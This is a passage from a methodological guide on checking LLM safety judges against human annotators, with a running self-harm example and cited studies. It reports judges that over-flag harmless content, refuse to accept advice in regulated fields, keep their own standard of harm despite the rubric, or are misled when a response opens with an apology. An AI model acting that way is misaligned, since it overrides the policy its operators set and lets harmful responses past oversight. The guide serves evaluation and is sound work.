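When both are low, the developer should work on the definition first. Suppose a different judge flagged 20 of the 100 contested harassment responses and 30 that all five annotators considered harmless. Its kappa for harassment would be only 0.21 against the majority label, and its Vanbelle and Albert coefficient would be 0.28. The 30 false alarms would clearly be the judge's errors, but nobody could say whether it was right to pass the other 80 contested responses, because the annotators don't agree on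 what harassment is.

### Where the missed items went

A table of the annotators' labels against the judge's shows which labels the judge gave the responses it missed in a category. The category's kappa doesn't show this, because it merges all the other labels. In the table below, each of a response's five votes counts as 0.2, so a response with three votes for harassment and two for safe adds 0.6 to the harassment row and 0.4 to the safe row.

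| Annotators' votes | Judge: safe | Judge: violence | Judge: hate | Judge: self-harm | Judge: harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Violence | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The two cells where the judge and the annotators disagree both contain 40. In the self-harm row, that is 40 responses on which the judge contradicted every annotator. The 40 in the "safe" row comes from two dissenting votes on each of 100 responses, where the judge agreed with the majority. The developer can tell these cases apart by making one table for responses on which the annotators all agreed and another for those on which they were divided.

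It also helps to make the same table for pairs of annotators. Two annotators chosen at random would disagree about harassment on 60 of the 1,000 responses, while the judge and a typical annotator disagree on 40. The two annotators would never disagree about self-harm.

Suppose the judge had labelled the 40 missed self-harm responses as violence instead of safe. Its kappa for self-harm would still be 0.32, and its kappa for violence would fall from 1 to 0.86. A filter that blocks every kind of harm would make no errors with this judge, but would let 40 harmful responses through with the original. A service that shows a crisis line when it detects self-harm would fail in the same 40 cases with either judge. The fix would also differ. Labelling self-harm as violence suggests that the rubric lacks a rule for violence against oneself, which one added sentence might fix. If the judge labels self-harm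 as safe, it either fails to detect the harm or treats it as allowed by the rubric.

A label table would also have shown why the kappa for misinformation in *IndicSafe* depended so much on how errors were weighted. *IndicSafe* reports that annotators often fell back on "ambiguous" or "unsafe" for this category, and a table would show that without a choice of weights.

### Too strict or too lenient

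The developer should next count the judge's misses and false alarms in the category. Errors that all run one way suggest that the judge applies a different standard from the annotators, while errors in both directions look more like noise. In the running example, the judge missed 40 self-harm responses and raised no false alarms. In tests by Berlin and Swanda, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano erred the other way. In 93% of its disagreements with the much larger Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions in the definition, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets.

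Totals over several categories can hide such patterns. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 112 annotators who had each rated the same 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most annotators called unsafe and flagged 21 that most called safe. The researchers read all 48 and found that GPT-4 was consistently more lenient than the annotators about advice and stricter about bias, though the two totals are close enough to look like noise. In 17 of the 27, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot gave a harmless answer, which the annotators still considered unsafe. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot had said something biased, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to object to a user's biased remark.

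In *StereoTales* (2026), whether models rate harm higher or lower than people do also depends on the subject. A panel of 247 people in the UK and 23 language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were on a five-point scale. The models' ratings were on average about 0.11 points lower than people's, but 0.12 points higher for stereotypes about gender. Both gaps are small, but correcting the models' general leniency by making them stricter throughout would have moved their ratings of gender stereotypes further from people's.

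### Reading the cases

The counts narrow the search, but someone has to read the responses to find out which label was right. That person should have the rubric and the response but not know which label came from the judge. Each case is then sorted by whether the rubric supports the annotators, supports the judge, or doesn't settle the matter. If there are too many disagreements to read, a random sample from each cell of the label table is enough.

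Under AILuminate's rule, a response may describe suicide but may not encourage it. If the 40 missed self-harm responses encourage disordered eating, the judge has missed one part of the category. If they only give facts about suicide, the annotators reacted to the topic and the judge was right, although its kappa is still 0.32. If they praise a fictional character's suicide, the rule may be too unclear about such cases.

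A judge's verdicts are easier to interpret when it also gives reasons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each judge add a one-line explanation to every verdict, which showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to chatbots giving any advice in regulated fields. But a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its verdict, so it is safer to treat it as a guess and test it by changing the rubric or the response and rerunning the judge.

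### Judges that follow their own rules

A judge may have learned a standard of harm in training and may keep applying it regardless of the rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges, mostly general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges were about equally accurate with and without the safety definition in their prompt. This could just mean that the definition matched what they had already learned, so the researchers also tried definitions that didn't match.

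One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a listed harm as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5%, so they made at most a third of the required changes, even if every change they made was correct.

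Most of the judges made no mistakes with a definition under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they weren't simply bad at following instructions. The Claude models and two specialised safety judges did worse. When the researchers removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the prompts into classes 1 and 2 using the same criteria, the judges responded to the new definitions more than twice as strongly, though still not fully.

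Berlin and Swanda's results seem to contradict this, because switching definitions of non-violent crime changed GPT-5.4's label on at least a fifth of conversations. But their definitions differed in which harms the category included, while Alloula and colleagues asked judges to treat harmful things as safe or harmless things as unsafe. Judges may follow a new boundary between two categories more readily than one between safe and harmful.

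A developer can run a similar test on the missed cases by writing a definition that names exactly that kind of content as a violation and checking whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the developer can try again with neutral labels. If the verdicts still don't change, rewriting the rubric further is unlikely to help.

### Apologies and unfamiliar words

Judges can also react to wording that has nothing to do with harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of 4,606 chatbot responses and asked 11 judges whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The versions were otherwise identical, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine judges preferred the version with the apology, by net margins of 39% to 97%, and one, Command R, preferred the original by 49%.

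Those models are now old, and choosing between two nearly identical texts is an unusual task. When the researchers added apologies to one chatbot's responses in ordinary comparisons with another chatbot, its win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points. The test is still worth repeating on a current judge, because good agreement with people doesn't rule out this fault. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so a judge that only checked for apologies would agree with people on most responses, but it would fail when a chatbot apologised and then gave the harmful information. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to mislead in this way.

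If most of the 40 self-harm responses that the judge missed begin with an apology and the 10 it caught do not, the apology may be causing the misses. The two groups may also differ in other ways, so the developer should test this by deleting the apologies from the missed responses, adding apologies to the caught ones, and checking which verdicts change.

A judge may also miss harm because a term was missing from its training data. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, which most of their judges had probably not been trained on. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explaining regional terms in a second set of prompts brought no consistent benefit, probably because the judges' training data already covered most of them. Adding an explanation is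 therefore an easy way to test missed cases that contain slang. If it changes the verdicts, a glossary in the prompt may be enough.

### When the annotators are wrong

Annotators can agree with one another and still misapply the rubric. Berlin and Swanda had people and three models label conversations using the same long definitions. The human majority and the model majority disagreed in 91 cases about whether someone in the conversation intended harm. The researchers examined all 91 and found two systematic errors by the annotators. Some had put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it was also non-violent crime. Others had flagged text that only sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target or political criticism of a public figure.

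If most annotators share such a habit, the human-only kappa will be high and the judge-panel kappa low, as with self-harm in the running example. A developer who looked only at these two figures would blame the judge.

The study doesn't report how many of the 91 cases were annotator errors. Its authors also wrote the definitions and favour using models for this work, so a neutral reader might have counted fewer. But the long definitions do seem to have been hard for people to apply. Three annotators failed to agree unanimously about non-violent crime on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the three models. (The models' unanimity doesn't show that they were right.)

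Annotators sometimes depart from the rubric because they care about something it leaves out. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. The form covered bias, violence and sexual content, but people also objected to distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that didn't match the prompt. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often about images they didn't rate as harmful.

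An optional comment box would be as useful for chatbot responses as for images, though the two raise different problems. From the comments, the developer can learn whether an annotator misunderstood the rule or disagreed with it. More training might correct a misunderstanding, while a disagreement is a reason to reconsider the rule. Comments are likely to be few, since annotators in this study left them on only 17% of the ratings and a third never wrote any.

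### Annotators from different groups

Annotators may disagree because they belong to groups that see harm differently. If the same two annotators always call the contested responses safe, the developer should ask what they have in common. Five annotators are too few to show whether a shared background explains the split, because two dissenters with the same background might agree for unrelated reasons.

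Movva and colleagues sorted the 112 DICES annotators into ten groups by race and gender, and compared GPT-4's ratings with the share of each group that called a conversation unsafe. Earlier research had found that the groups rated the conversations differently, with white men, for example, more likely to call them safe. GPT-4's correlation with every group fell within the range expected from randomly chosen annotators. But the ranges were wide, so even 112 annotators were too few to rule out that GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. How well individual annotators matched GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as across the whole panel.

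Omar and colleagues have since developed a way to run the AltRA-test separately for each group. In their simulations with a large and a small group of annotators, a judge that followed only the large group usually passed the ordinary test, so passing it doesn't show that a judge represents everyone. On DICES, they defined 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with all annotators together, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx annotators and in two other groups.

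These failures are weak evidence of a real difference. All of them were narrow, and with 13 tests even a good judge will often fail one. In eight of the 13 groups, human agreement was also below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. The test covered the overall safety rating, not individual harm categories. Testing each category within each group would require far more annotators and harmful responses than most developers have.

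### Errors that people and the judge share

None of these comparisons can detect an error that the judge and the annotators both make. Suppose 30 of the 600 responses that the judge and all five annotators called safe actually encourage disordered eating, but they all took them for ordinary diet advice. Every kappa in the running example stays the same. But the true number of self-harm responses is 80 instead of 50, so the judge caught 12.5% of them instead of 20%, and the annotators missed 30.

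The *DICES Dataset* suggests that a human majority can miss a lot. In 30% of the 350 conversations, safety experts said the conversation was unsafe and the crowd's majority said it was safe. The reverse happened in 4%. A judge that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore disagree with the experts about a third of the time. The experts may be wrong in some cases, but they write the guidelines for such ratings, so their interpretation of the guidelines deserves weight.

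Omar and colleagues say that their test can't detect shared errors. But when they simulated people and judges who tended to choose the same wrong label, the test still passed fewer than 5% of the judges that were worse than the people. Shared errors may therefore matter less when the developer only wants to know whether the judge is as good as an annotator than when the developer publishes how often a chatbot causes harm.

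An expert who did not label the data should look for these hidden cases by reading some of the responses on which everyone agreed. A random sample of 60 of the 600 "safe" responses would include about three of the 30 hidden cases, with about a 4% chance of including none. The developer can also add test responses that clearly break one part of the rubric and check whether both the annotators and the judge catch them.

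### What to change

Rewriting the definition is the right choice when the rubric doesn't settle the cases, or when both people and the judge misapply it. Berlin and Swanda raised the F1 score for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65 with small changes to only the passages that had caused disagreement. But it is easy to adjust the definition until it matches whatever the judge does, so someone responsible for the policy should decide each case on its merits before writing the rule. Clearer wording also doesn't guarantee a better judge. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer wording brought the judges closer to each other but not to people.

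If the rubric is clear and the annotators apply it correctly, the developer should change the judge, for example by using neutral labels, adding a glossary or switching to a different model. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new policy, so the developer should test each candidate for both rather than rely on its overall agreement with people. The tests should include responses that the old judge got wrong as well as ordinary ones.

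Sending cases to people works well when a judge flags too much. If it catches all 50 self-harm responses and also flags 200 harmless ones, people need to read 250 responses instead of 1,000. This works badly for the judge in the running example because its 40 misses are among the 640 responses it called safe. People would have to read all 640, nearly two thirds of the data, unless another filter could pick out the suspicious ones.

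A category should not have a score if it has only five cases or if people still disagree after a rewrite, because a precise-looking rate will mislead readers. For harassment in the running example, the developer could instead report that annotators split three to two on 100 of the 1,000 responses. Some of this disagreement may never go away. After all their revisions, Berlin and Swanda still found 191 disagreements between leading models. In most of those they checked by hand, two parts of the definition supported different answers.

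After any change, the developer needs a fresh sample. If the 40 missed responses become examples in the judge's prompt, the judge may well label all 50 self-harm responses correctly the next time without being any better at recognising new ones. Rerunning the old cases is a useful check that the change worked and broke nothing else, but it doesn't measure how the judge will do on other responses. If the definition changed, people must also label the new sample under the new definition, in every category, because some responses that counted as violence may now count as self-harm.

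Even a new sample can make a change look more effective than it was. Developers usually try to fix the category with the lowest kappa, and the lowest of several estimates is often low partly by chance. That kappa will tend to rise on the next sample even if nothing has improved. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, the developer can account for this by running both the old and new versions on the new sample and comparing the results.
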